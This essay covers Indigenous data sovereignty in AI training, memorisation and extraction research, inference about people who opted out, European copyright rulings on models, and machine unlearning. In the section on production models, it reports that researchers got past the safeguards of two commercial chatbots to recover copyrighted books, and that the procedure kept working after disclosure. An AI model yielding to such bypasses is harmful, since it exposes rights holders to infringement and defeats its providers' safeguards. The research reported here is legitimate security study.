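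The alliance wrote CARE partly in answer to the open data movement, whose principles aim to make data easy to find and reuse. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that an AI training corpus can be fully open and still violate a community's collective authority. In *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), the Global Indigenous Data Alliance added that CARE is a minimum standard, that a people's own rules take priority, and that CARE also applies to data collected in the past. That would include the recordings anthropologists made a century ago.

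Neither CARE nor OCAP is law. The First Nations Information Governance Centre writes that no Western law recognises a community's rights in its information, which is largely why First Nations created OCAP. After researchers misrepresented the principles, the Centre registered the name as a trademark, which gives it a legal say over use of the name but not of the data.

### Why individual consent cannot settle it

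Suppose an initiated member of a community describes a secret ceremony to a chatbot and leaves on the setting that lets the company train on her chats. She has agreed to the company's terms, but the ceremony was not hers alone to disclose, and the others cannot withdraw it. Shedlock, an interviewee in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, calls individual ownership of data a very Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea, because many people hold the knowledge of a family or tribe at any one time.

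The dead cannot consent to the use of their images and voices. Many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities restrict showing pictures of people who have died, and the relatives or community decide when the restriction ends. AI makes the lack of consent more serious because it could be used to imitate the dead. 1News reports in *What is real?* (2025) that Te Taka Keegan, who develops synthetic Māori voices at the University of Waikato, sees a "clear possibility" of reviving a past voice if enough recordings exist.

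A language is the hardest of all to protect, because a company can approach its speakers one by one, as a translation company did with Māori speakers. Suppose such a company wants 300 hours of speech and pays 30 speakers to record ten hours each. *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, by Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, counts about 71,000 highly proficient speakers of Māori. Thirty speakers are 0.04% of that number, so the company could succeed even if everyone else refused.

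### Blood samples and access to land

Indigenous communities had this dispute with geneticists before they had it with AI developers. From 1990, Arizona State University researchers took blood from more than 200 members of the Havasupai tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. The donors understood that it was for research on diabetes, a common illness in the tribe. Scientists also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that it originated in the canyon. The consent form had referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, so the university could argue that individuals had agreed to some of this research.

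A tribe member, Carletta Tilousi, found out in 2003 when she attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The tribe banned the university's employees from its reservation, and the tribe and some of its members sued. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, returned the remaining blood and apologised. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether a tribe can forbid a use that its members' consent forms might allow.

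In 2002 the Navajo Nation, whose reservation is the largest in the United States, placed a moratorium on genetic research within its jurisdiction until it had rules for it. The Nation's own review board has to approve studies of people on its land, so a university that ignored the moratorium would risk losing access for all its other research there. The moratorium also has a drawback for the Navajo, since geneticists know less about inherited diseases in populations they have not studied. Navajo officials began to reconsider it in 2017.

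The researchers needed access to land and people, which both tribes controlled. The Havasupai could also recover the vials. An AI developer that already has copies of a people's recordings doesn't need to visit, and returning a file doesn't delete the developer's other copies.

### How Te Hiku Media gathered Māori speech

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built its speech technology on access control and collective permission. It has interviewed native-speaking elders since the 1990s and kept the recordings. The Spinoff puts the digitised archive at around 1,000 hours. That much audio is hard to search without transcripts, so Te Hiku wanted software that could transcribe Māori. Duncan and colleagues, who work there, write that data sovereignty obliged them to use only speech collected with proper permission.

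The elders' recordings were not enough, because the software also had to understand children and people who had learned Māori later in life. Te Hiku ran a public campaign called Kōrero Māori. In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, providing more than 300 hours of labelled speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. The volunteers gave their recordings under a licence that commits Te Hiku to using them only for the benefit of Māori.

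Te Hiku turned down several companies that offered to commercialise the data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that Māori should decide whether Siri, Apple's voice assistant, speaks Māori. A sale would have left that decision with the buyer.

Te Hiku trained its first model on nearly 400 hours of labelled speech. A later model, which also handles New Zealand English, has 120 million weights, compared with 1,550 million in the largest versions of OpenAI's Whisper. On Te Hiku's own test, the word error rate fell from 27% for the first version to 10% for the latest that Duncan and colleagues describe. This rate counts words that the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds.

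The test consists of 4,835 sentences by 37 speakers, including four native speakers born before 1930 whose pronunciation Te Hiku particularly wants to preserve. When the model improved on those four, it became slightly worse on younger speakers, and the team accepted the loss. The team has not published the test, to protect the language community's sovereignty, so outsiders can't check the 10%. Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test favours the Māori spoken in the far north.

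### The criticism of Whisper

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web to transcribe speech and translate it into English. *Mai Ho‘omāuna i ka ‘Ai* (Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, 2024) cites 1,381 hours of Māori and 338 of Hawaiian in the training audio, figures taken from OpenAI's paper. The Māori audio was 0.2% of the total, but it was more than Te Hiku had in its digitised archive.

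Four members of Te Hiku's team responded with the essay *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni et al., 2023). Its main questions, according to Willison (2023), a software developer who writes about AI, were where OpenAI got the Indigenous data, who gave it access, and who gave it the right to build something from the data and publish the result. OpenAI did not answer Context's request for comment. Some Māori speakers may have posted their recordings willingly, but posting a video online does not amount to permission from a tribe or from the other people speaking in it.

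The essay's title is a strong charge that depends partly on whether Whisper does harm. The model was poor at Māori when OpenAI released it. In Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, the largest version scored 10.2 for translating Māori into English and 34.6 for German, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with a human translation. Even that low score is hard to interpret, because the Māori part of the public test, FLEURS, has serious faults. Duncan and colleagues found only four speakers in it, two of them with poor pronunciation, and sentences with beginners' grammar mistakes. They worry that learners and other developers will copy such errors. A better Whisper would remove that concern but leave the question of permission open.

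In the public discussion for one version of Whisper, a user named mmitchell proposed in *Māori language governance & removal* that OpenAI work with Māori to clarify how their data may be used, then retrain and re-release the model without the Māori language. The first reply pointed out that this version understood only English and directed the request to the multilingual one. Anyone could already download the multilingual weights, so a new release would not have affected existing copies. OpenAI's next large version, released in November 2023, still included Māori.

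According to Best of AI's summary, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in colonisation*, Te Hiku's team also trained Whisper further on Māori and New Zealand English, and the error rate fell considerably. The team said it would not use such a model in its services.

### Licences and labels

Kaitiakitanga is a Māori concept of guardianship, in which someone looks after a thing for others without owning it outright. Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence turns this concept into legal terms. According to The Spinoff, contributors keep ownership of their data, and nobody may use the tools for discrimination or surveillance. The terms for Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription service, also forbid using it to build Māori datasets or language models, which would let a company copy the tool's abilities without access to the recordings. Te Hiku leaves guardianship of uploaded recordings with whoever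 uploaded them.

A licence binds people who accept it, for instance to get an account or a copy of the data. ITU reports that all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships come under the licence, so a partner that broke the terms could face a claim for breach of contract. A company that collects a Māori interview from YouTube has not accepted the licence. If Te Hiku made the recording, it could still rely on copyright, subject to the limits of that law. No court appears to have ruled on the licence. In practice, Te Hiku protects its recordings largely by keeping them itself. Keoni Mahelona, one of its leaders, advises other communities in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022) not to store data on "free" platforms such as YouTube or Facebook.

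Communities can label cultural material that they do not possess. Local Contexts, an organisation that Jane Anderson and Kim Christen founded in 2010, offers Traditional Knowledge Labels, which communities adapt and attach to items in other people's collections. A label can state that the material is sacred, that it is suitable only for a certain season or that nobody should sell it. The Passamaquoddy Tribe in Maine has added labels to the Library of Congress's catalogue entries for songs and stories that an anthropologist recorded on wax cylinders in 1890. The labels have Passamaquoddy names, one of which means "this is not sold".

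Local Contexts also provides notices, which a museum or researcher attaches to show that Indigenous interests exist but the community has not yet added labels with its own terms. A notice invites contact.

A community can label material even when it does not own the copyright and so cannot license it. The village elders could ask an archive to label the visitor's photograph of their ceremony, even though the visitor owns the copyright. But nobody has to follow a label, and because it is usually in the catalogue record, a crawler that takes only the sound file or picture misses it. Labels are most useful when the institution that holds the material acts on them, for example by requiring permission before a download.

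Communities can also write bans on data mining into a website's terms. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete data taken from it, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). The project could identify its own entries, which would be much harder for a people whose stories are scattered across travel sites and old books.

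### Treaties, national law and tribal codes

In May 2024 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, adopted a treaty on genetic resources and the traditional knowledge connected with them. It requires patent applicants to disclose which country or people such a resource or such knowledge came from if their invention is based on it. If a company trained a model on recordings of healers and applied for a patent on a plant extract the model suggested, it might have to name the healers' people. The treaty would not restrict the training or require the company to ask them for permission. It does not cover songs, images or languages, and a patent office generally cannot cancel a patent for failure to disclose unless there was fraud. The treaty takes effect only after 15 countries have joined.

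New Zealand's law goes further in principle. In 1986 the Waitangi Tribunal, which examines breaches of the 1840 treaty between Māori and the British Crown, agreed that the Māori language is a taonga, a treasure. According to Mahelona's slides, also from *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* (2022), the tribunal's recommendations are generally not binding, and the government carried them out to varying degrees. Such claims can still bring resources. A settlement over 4G radio frequencies helped fund Te Hiku's speech research.

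A more practical change came in 2025, when New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner issued a code for biometric systems such as face recognition. Organisations must consider the cultural effects on Māori when they decide whether a system is proportionate. This gives a collective concern some legal weight, though each organisation makes the assessment itself and the code does not cover text or ordinary recordings. Tukaki (2026) reports in *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* that the commissioner again linked privacy protection to Māori views of data and culture in July 2026.

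Australia adopted a framework for Indigenous data in 2024, but it guides federal agencies, not AI companies. The government has also promised a law to protect Indigenous knowledge and cultural expressions. Musicians have an immediate interest in such a law. In *AI Music Scraping Sparks Fears for Indigenous Cultural Rights*, Husband (2026) reports that artists and intellectual property experts are alarmed by the use of Māori, Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander music.

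A 2021 Canadian act commits the federal government to aligning its laws with the UN declaration. In December 2025 British Columbia's appeal court went further, ruling that the province's own act gave the declaration immediate legal effect. The premier responded that the government would amend the act. The case concerned mining claims, not data, but it shows how Article 31 could become enforceable in a national court, and how a government might resist. The UN devoted its International Day of the World's Indigenous Peoples in August 2025 to AI, but this created no new duties.

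Tribal law can bind outsiders more firmly, within limits. The First Nations Information Governance Centre reports that First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research and signed data-sharing agreements. An agreement can bind researchers even after they leave, because they have promised to return or delete the data. American tribes can restrict data collection on their reservations, but not beyond them. None of these laws yet gives a people a general right to stop a foreign company from training on recordings that are already online.

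### Refuse, build or take part

Indigenous people disagree about what to do with this limited control. Hill (2026) reports in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* that Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, wants Māori data to stay in Māori hands. Craig compares today's AI systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, which European powers used to claim lands where other peoples already lived. She sees data as something to look after, like other living treasures. On this view, when Māori give data away, their communities also lose its value.

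Others fear that staying out will leave Indigenous people with tools that somebody else designed. Dan Te Whenua Walker argues that Indigenous people should help shape AI and not merely consume it, according to Tukaki's *Who Owns the Future?* (2026). Tukaki's *Māori-Led AI* (2026) describes a partnership, announced in August, that aims to make tikanga (Māori custom) central to AI.

For a language with few speakers, refusing to share data can have serious drawbacks. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) reports that AI models mistranslate traditional Hawaiian stories and leave out the ʻokina, a letter that marks a catch in the throat and can change a word's meaning. A project called Lauleo has collected Hawaiian speech from volunteers to improve transcription. Chaparala and colleagues, whose team includes Hawaiian-language scholars in Hilo, went further and built on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition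 model. They took their title from a Hawaiian saying that means "don't waste food", and concluded that people working on a language with few options should use all the data they have.

Chaparala and colleagues tested Whisper on 57 short clips of Hawaiian, less than eight minutes in all. It got about 22% of the words wrong. They then trained a small language model on 1.5 million words of Hawaiian, using the modern texts with permission, and used it to help choose between Whisper's possible transcripts. This lowered the error rate to about 20%. The improvement is small, but even 22% is surprisingly low for a model trained on no Hawaiian text, and neither result required a campaign of 2,500 volunteers.

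Chaparala and colleagues thank Mahelona, who is Native Hawaiian, among others for discussing the work, so this disagreement has not prevented cooperation. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a community may benefit from a model that somebody built without its permission. Using Whisper doesn't make OpenAI's collection of the speech more legitimate, but it makes it harder to ask for the data's removal later, because people will have come to depend on the model.

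Te Hiku's approach is the most attractive of the three, because the speakers get the tools and still make the decisions, but it is also the hardest to copy. Te Hiku had decades of recordings, staff who could build models, government support and, by 2022, 15 million dollars in funding. A people with 500 speakers and no radio station may have to choose between a model built by outsiders and no model at all.

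Keegan's project shows a possible middle way. Google offered him unsolicited funding with no conditions, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led sovereign AI* (2026). The team recorded a respected speaker, Katipa, reading thousands of sentences, and built a synthetic voice that the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* describes as hard to tell from the original. Keegan wants other tribes to use the method to build voices in their own dialects. The team keeps control because the grant has no conditions, but such funding may not come again. Pam reports that a Wellington company has donated the computing power for one year.

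### Who speaks for a people

According to Pam, Keegan did not think the university should decide what happens to the voice. He is discussing guardianship with Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the three tribes that Katipa belongs to, and has not published the model. The decision could have gone to Katipa alone, to her family, to the tribes or to all Māori. Her consent is necessary because the voice is hers, but the dialect and the model's later uses affect the others too.

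Te Hiku has strong authority over its archive because the five tribes own the organisation and their elders asked it to build the tools. It has a weaker claim to speak about the Māori language as a whole, since other tribes and many city dwellers also speak it. Under Jones's rule that the communities that supplied the data should decide how it is used, Te Hiku could refuse the use of its recordings without refusing the use of everyone else's.

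The principles leave open who has the final say. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance puts local rules first, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre lets each First Nation interpret OCAP for itself, but an elected council and a group of traditional elders may disagree. In Canada and the United States, colonial legislation shaped many of the elected councils, so some members regard the elders as the rightful authority. CARE recognises both collective and individual consent but has no rule for which prevails when they conflict.

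The US government's health research programme All of Us faced this conflict after it began recruiting nationally in 2018. Native Americans living in cities joined as individuals, and tribal leaders objected that nobody had consulted their nations about data that could reveal information about all their members. The programme held back those participants' data while it consulted the tribes. A permanent tribal veto would have overridden the wishes of some participants who wanted to contribute, perhaps because of an illness in the family.

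Who can refuse on behalf of a people should depend on how a disclosure would affect the rest of the group. The custodians of a secret ceremony should be able to refuse even when a member is willing to share it, because one release harms everyone bound to keep the secret and nobody can undo it. For everyday speech, each community should decide about its own recordings, since a veto for every tribe that speaks Māori would let the most reluctant one deny a transcription tool to all the others. Developers can follow either rule only if they know which community a recording came from, and OpenAI has not told Māori whose voices are in its 1,381 hours of recordings in the language.

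## What a trained model keeps from the data, and what it can infer without it

Even a developer that publishes its training corpus may not know what its model has kept from each person. Objectors may want to stop a model from storing an exact text or picture, imitating a style or voice, or revealing facts about them or their group. Opting out works best against exact copies. If a community keeps its prayers out of the corpus, the model is unlikely to reproduce them unless other websites have copied them. If a developer leaves out an illustrator's pictures, somebody can still teach the model her style from a few examples. A model may also infer a woman's faith from what it has learned about people like her, even if none of her writing was in the training data.

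### Testing for a memorised text

Nobody can search a model's weights for a memorised prayer the way they would search a folder, so researchers try to make the model reproduce the text. They call this extraction.

In the standard test for memorization, a researcher takes 100 consecutive tokens (words or fragments of words) from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces exactly the next 50, which is about 37 English words.

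The same opening can lead to different continuations, because the software usually picks each token at random, favouring the probable ones. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated the probability of the exact continuation by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the model gives each correct token in a 50-token continuation a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so it should appear about once in 200 attempts. At 50% per token, it would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts. The researchers counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%. In books published after the models' training, only copyright notices and popular quotations came near that threshold.

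Short matches are weaker evidence that a model has memorised a text. If a community gives a chatbot the words "for ever and" from one of its prayers, the chatbot may add "ever, amen", but it would do the same for a prayer written yesterday. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the results with similar texts that the model cannot have seen. The researchers gave OLMo 2, a model with a public training corpus, the openings of Wikipedia passages. It correctly added the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages in its corpus and for 1.84% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was predictable wording. The community could run the same check by writing a few new prayers in the traditional style and testing the chatbot on them.

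The same researchers call a text extractable only if the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of attempts. Some book passages showed signs of memorisation, but at probabilities so low that no user would ever see them. A developer could therefore truthfully say that its chatbot does not recite a text, even though the model's weights store it. This would satisfy an author who fears lost sales, but not a monk who believes that no machine should hold the prayer.

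A failed extraction test does not prove that a text is absent from a model. Cooper and Lemley's team could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B when they prompted it with 50 tokens from the book at a time, and nearly 80% when they used 800 tokens.

### Books recovered from language models

Some estimates suggest that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). These averages are a poor guide to whether a model has memorised a particular author's work, because memorisation is very uneven.

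The 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had memorised almost nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3, the pirated collection the books came from. Yet 96.3% of the first *Harry Potter* book and 49.1% of *The Alchemist* were extractable from it, compared with less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, whose author had sued Meta. Starting from the text "Mr. and Mrs. D" and continuing from its own output, the model wrote out nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book.

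Models memorised popular books the most, probably because many websites repeat their text. Microsoft's Phi 4, which had not trained on whole copyrighted books, could still complete lines from the King James Bible that one of the books quotes. A model is therefore more likely to memorise a well-known prayer than an obscure one. If hundreds of websites quote a prayer, a model may memorise it even if the community's own site blocks every crawler.

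How much a model memorises also depends on its developers' choices. DeepSeek and Qwen models of about the same size as Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only 3.9% and 5.8% of *The Alchemist*, and removing duplicates from a corpus before training reduces memorisation.

Companies that sell access to a model can add safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with a plain request, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. After they had told the companies and waited 90 days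 to publish, their procedure still worked on some of the systems.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that commercial models trained further on one author's novels reproduced up to 85–90% of books by other authors, but this higher figure is disputed. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that the count includes runs of as few as five matching words, far below the usual minimum of 37, and that the prompts may have given away some of the text. The breakdown in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* supports the first objection. In its experiments on other authors' books, 77% of the words counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs longer than 50. Cooper accepts that the longest runs, of several hundred words, are genuine. The experiments show that further training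 can bring out text a model has memorised, but not that it can bring out most of a typical book.

Researchers have also recovered a small number of training pictures from image generators. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most repeated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each. They found about 100 near-copies, including a portrait of an American evangelist. If a visitor's photograph of a village ceremony has only a copy or two online, a model is much less likely to reproduce it.

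### Why models keep rare examples

Models recite famous texts because those texts appear many times in the training data, but a model may also have to remember things that appear only once. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed mathematically when accuracy requires this.

Suppose a model learns to label photographs as weddings, funerals or festivals. The training corpus contains thousands of ordinary weddings and a single picture of a wedding in a small community with customs of its own. Feldman measures memorisation by training the model with and without one example and comparing how often it labels that example correctly:

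| Picture | Correct if in the training data | Correct if left out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary wedding | 99% | 98% | 1 point |
| The community's wedding | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

The percentages are invented for illustration. The model can learn to recognise an ordinary wedding from the other ordinary weddings, but it can classify the community's wedding correctly only by memorising its label.

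A model could ignore such oddities, but it would be less accurate. During training, there is no way to distinguish a one-off picture from the first example of a type that will recur, and in data with many rare types, enough of these lone examples are of types that do recur. Feldman calculates a case with 50,000 examples, about 17% of which are the only one of their type. A model that did not fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

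Unusual people and small groups are therefore at greater risk. One person's picture has little effect on what a model learns about the majority, but what it learns about a small community may come from a few identifiable members. If one of them opts out, the model may become noticeably worse for the rest. Training methods that protect privacy by limiting memorisation have a similar effect, because they tend to reduce accuracy more for rare groups. In one experiment that Feldman cites, such training lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%.

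Feldman's proof concerns labels, not word-for-word text, so it does not show that a model can redraw the community's wedding. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes it as unclear how far such theoretical results apply to typical datasets. But *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that remembering rare examples also helps models combine them in new ways, which would give developers another reason to keep those examples.

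### Imitating a style without the artist's work

Greg Rutkowski worried less about exact copies of his paintings than about new pictures that looked like his. *Opt-In Art* (Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model needs to train on any art before it can imitate an artist.

Researchers trained an image generator, first called "Art-Free", on about nine million photographs. They had removed pictures whose captions or content suggested paintings, drawings or other art. In a sample of 10,000 remaining pictures, 71 still contained art, mostly sculptures, installations and logos, and none contained paintings. The researchers estimate that a third of the pictures used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 contain art.

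They then taught the model the styles of 17 artists, one at a time, using 9 to 50 paintings for each. Paid participants saw three of an artist's works and chose which of two generated pictures matched them better. Participants chose the photograph-trained model's picture over one from Stable Diffusion 1.4, prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% of the time. That share fell to 31.5% when Stable Diffusion used a method that let it copy the style from a reference picture, so training on a large amount of art still helps.

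The artists included Van Gogh, Picasso and Matisse, whose styles are easy to recognise. The experiment does not show that 20 pictures would be enough for Rutkowski's crowded fantasy scenes, and the judges were ordinary internet users, not illustrators. Still, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge, restricting the training data may not protect a style.

If a developer left out Rutkowski's pictures and other people's imitations of them, typing his name would probably no longer produce his style. That would stop casual users, who made most of the requests he complained about, but not somebody with a few dozen of his pictures and the time to train the model further. Copying the pictures may infringe his copyright, but he would have to find the person who did it before he could act. Somebody has already built a generator devoted to his style.

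In January 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that could imitate a speaker's voice from a three-second recording. It had trained on thousands of other people's voices, so it could imitate a speaker who had opted out of training.

### What other people's data reveal

A model can also infer facts about people who have given it no data. Suppose a religious community has 1,000 members, of whom 100 opt out of all data collection. Of the remaining 900, 720 (80%) decline a certain vaccine. If a model trained on their data can identify a woman as a member of the community, perhaps from her surname and village, it will predict with about 80% confidence that she declines the vaccine too, even though she opted out.

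The guess is reliable only if people who opt out resemble everyone else. Members who accept the vaccine might opt out more often, to hide this from their neighbours. If only 40 of the 100 people who opted out had declined the vaccine, the guess would be wrong for most of them. The company would not know this, and the woman could correct the guess only by disclosing what she wanted to keep private.

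Further opt-outs would do little to prevent this kind of inference. If 950 members opted out and the other 50 were typical, the model's estimate of the share who declined the vaccine would probably still fall between 69% and 91%. Knowing more about a member, such as her age, would make the guess about her more precise. If 285 of the 300 members over 60 declined the vaccine, the model could put the chance that a 70-year-old woman in the group declined it at 95%.

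DNA raises the same problem. In 2018, police in California identified a serial killer through distant relatives whose DNA profiles were on a genealogy website, although he had not uploaded his own.

One person's decision to share data can affect others who had no say in it, which economists call a data externality. *Too Much Data*, a 2022 paper by Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, analyses this effect. Suppose a company would pay a woman $10 to know for certain whether she declines a vaccine. If it can already use her neighbours' data to make a guess worth $7 to it, it will offer her at most $3. She also has less privacy left to protect, so she may accept. When everybody reasons this way, people share more than they would choose to as a group, and the low price makes it look as if they care little about privacy.

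A model can also infer personal details from what a person writes to it, or from what they write about unrelated subjects. In *Beyond Memorization*, a 2023 paper, Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as age, income and place of birth. The best model, GPT-4, guessed correctly about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of what human investigators would cost. One example of a clue was a complaint about waiting at a junction to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so today's models are probably better at this. The inferences did not depend on the users' comments being in the training data, so opting out of training would not have protected them.

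Data protection law covers some of these guesses. In the EU, a guess about an identifiable person is that person's personal data, and in 2022 the Court of Justice held that data that indirectly reveal somebody's sexual orientation count as sensitive. The woman could therefore object if a company recorded the guess in a file about her, but not to the general pattern in the model, which is about nobody in particular. The test European data protection authorities use to decide whether a model is anonymous concerns the people whose data was used to train it, so it does not cover an accurate guess about someone whose data was not used.

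### Whether a model contains a copy

Copyright law deals with exact copies. In November 2025, courts in Germany and England ruled days apart on whether a model contains such copies, and they reached opposite results.

In Munich, the collecting society GEMA, which manages songwriters' rights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics, since ChatGPT could reproduce them. It also found that storing them in the weights was itself a reproduction under copyright law, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover this. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics "both in the model and in outputs" or face a fine of up to 250,000 euros for each breach (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). OpenAI also has to pay damages and disclose how much it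 earned from the lyrics.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the use of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, according to Tobitt (2025). It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy. But the claim failed because, on the evidence, the model's weights had never contained copies of Getty's pictures, as Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

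The evidence explains part of the difference between the rulings. ChatGPT had recited the lyrics, while the London court found no stored copies of Getty's photographs. Both findings fit the research on memorisation, since a language model can store a popular lyric while an image generator stores few of its training pictures. The courts might still disagree about a model that had memorised a picture. In July 2026 the Munich court ruled for GEMA again, over six songs and the music generator Suno. It compared the weights to an MP3 or JPEG file, which counts as a copy although it discards some of the original, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). On that reasoning, a model can contain a copy of a work without holding it in a recognisable form, if somebody can get the work back out.

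OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and the case went to Munich's Higher Regional Court. Getty received permission that month to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and the Court of Appeal took up the case in 2026. Getty argues that an article can be an infringing copy even if it contains no copy. The Court of Justice of the European Union may not settle the question soon, because its adviser in the *Like Company* case recommended leaving the questions about training unanswered.

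Even if GEMA and Getty win, where the models are stored may limit what they gain. The Munich order covers storage on computers in Germany. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion has entered Britain, while the web version runs on servers abroad and presumably would not be covered by a British ruling. Both cases also help only copyright owners who can show that the model stores their work.

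The Munich order goes further than an opt-out usually does for a songwriter whose lyrics a model has memorised, because it applies to a finished model. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*, the judges accepted that a developer cannot easily remove data from a trained model, but they still made the company responsible for preventing further infringements. A filter could stop ChatGPT from reciting the lyrics, but it would leave them in the weights.

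## Removing data from a trained model: retraining and unlearning

A court can order a company to remove someone's work from a trained model, as the Munich court did when it ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing song lyrics in its models as well as in ChatGPT's answers. Such an order is hard to carry out because the model's weights hold no separate entry for a song or a person. Researchers call the data to be removed the "forget set" and the rest of the training data the "retain set". They usually consider removal successful if nobody could distinguish the changed model from one trained only on the retain set.

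This standard is weaker than many objectors would like. Suppose a developer removes a village's own account of its ceremony, but the remaining training data includes a travel site's description of it. A model trained without the village's account could still describe the ceremony and meet the standard.

### Retraining from scratch

The surest way to meet the standard is to delete the forget set from the corpus and train a new model from random weights. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by computer scientists and lawyers, notes that researchers often call this the "gold standard", but that it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models.

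Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 31 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, that comes to about $62 million, before salaries and failed experiments. On the 16,000 chips that Meta used, training would take about 80 days, while a company in the EU normally has one month to answer a request for erasure. The leading models of 2026 have probably cost several times as much to train.

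A company can save money by collecting removal requests and retraining once for all of them. It can also wait until it trains its next model from scratch, when leaving out the objectors' data costs almost nothing extra. Retraining is very expensive only if the company has to replace a finished model early, so the cost is a better reason for keeping an old model than for using the same data in a new one.

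Retraining removes only the data the developer has found. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a woman's request that a company delete pictures of her would include family photographs or pictures in which she stands in the background.

### Splitting the corpus in advance

A developer that expects deletion requests can prepare for them before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

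1. The developer divides the corpus into shards and puts each item in only one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and these models exchange nothing.
3. Within a shard, it adds the data one slice at a time and saves a copy of the weights before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it puts the question to all the models and combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
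5. To delete an item, it goes back to the copy saved before that item's slice and trains that one model again from there, without the item.

With 20 shards, deleting one illustrator's picture means retraining on 5% of the corpus, and the slices save up to a third of that on average. The advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. Suppose 20 people each ask for the deletion of one item, and their items lie in random shards. Any given shard escapes one request with a probability of 19/20, and all 20 requests with a probability of (19/20)^20, or about 36%. The expected share of shards that need retraining is therefore

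1 − (1 − 1/20)^20 ≈ 64%.

With 60 requests, an average of 95% of the shards need retraining, so SISA saves almost no computation. Even a single request can require retraining everything if the text is popular. For example, if 200 websites quote a prayer, all 20 shards almost certainly contain copies of it and must be retrained to remove it.

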